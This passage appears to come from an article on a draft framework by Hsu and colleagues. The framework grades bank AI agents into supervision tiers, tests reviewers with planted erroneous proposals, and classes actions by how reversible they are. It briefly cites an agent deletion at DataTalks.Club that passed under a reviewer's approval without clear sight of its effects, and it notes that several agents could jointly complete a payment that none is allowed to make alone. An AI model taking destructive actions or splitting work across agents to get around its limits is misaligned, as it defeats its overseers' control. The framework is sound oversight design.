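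| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Not applicable |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task in steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
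| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, by entering a tested safe state |

To qualify for T2, a bank must show that its reviewers think about what they approve. Evidence includes how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Reviewers must also see exactly what an action will affect. Alexey Grigorev's approval of the DataTalks.Club deletion would not have met this last requirement.

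If the logs show that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, regardless of its settings. T3 still involves some supervision, since a person has to respond when the agent asks for help. The evidence supports treating reflexive approval as more than no supervision, because Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands but still refused 13.6% of them.

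T3 may even be too generous a classification. A T3 agent recognises when it needs help, but an agent designed for T2 may send every action for approval without marking the dangerous ones, so nothing prompts a reviewer who has stopped reading to start again. The draft's separate "unprofiled" status, for agents whose fallback or limits are unspecified, may fit such an agent better. Hsu and colleagues also argue that a well-designed T4 agent can be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

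Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted proposals that contain a material error, while software blocks those proposals from taking effect. A bank would need many of these tests, because a reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate of almost 14%, by the same calculation as for restore drills. The draft doesn't set a pass mark, and it acknowledges that such thresholds need testing in practice and that employers could misuse the results to punish staff.

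The profile also sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Internal notes are reversible, messages to customers are hard to reverse, and transfers of money are irreversible. A bank lists which classes an agent may and may not use, and can also limit the value and speed of transactions. These lists cover much of what recovery limits miss. They also have to cover agents working together, since one agent might look up an account, another prepare a payment and a third submit it, even though none could do all three alone.

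The classes are too coarse to replace recovery times. Hsu and colleagues list deploying software to production as irreversible, but the online shop can restore its checkout page in three minutes. They list updates to customer records as reversible, though a bank might need weeks to find and correct thousands of wrong records. A bank could use the classes to identify actions it can't undo, and use the permission rule to check whether it can undo the others in time.

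Both of the draft's example profiles expire after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. It is still unknown whether banks can use the scheme consistently. Hsu and colleagues plan to test first whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.
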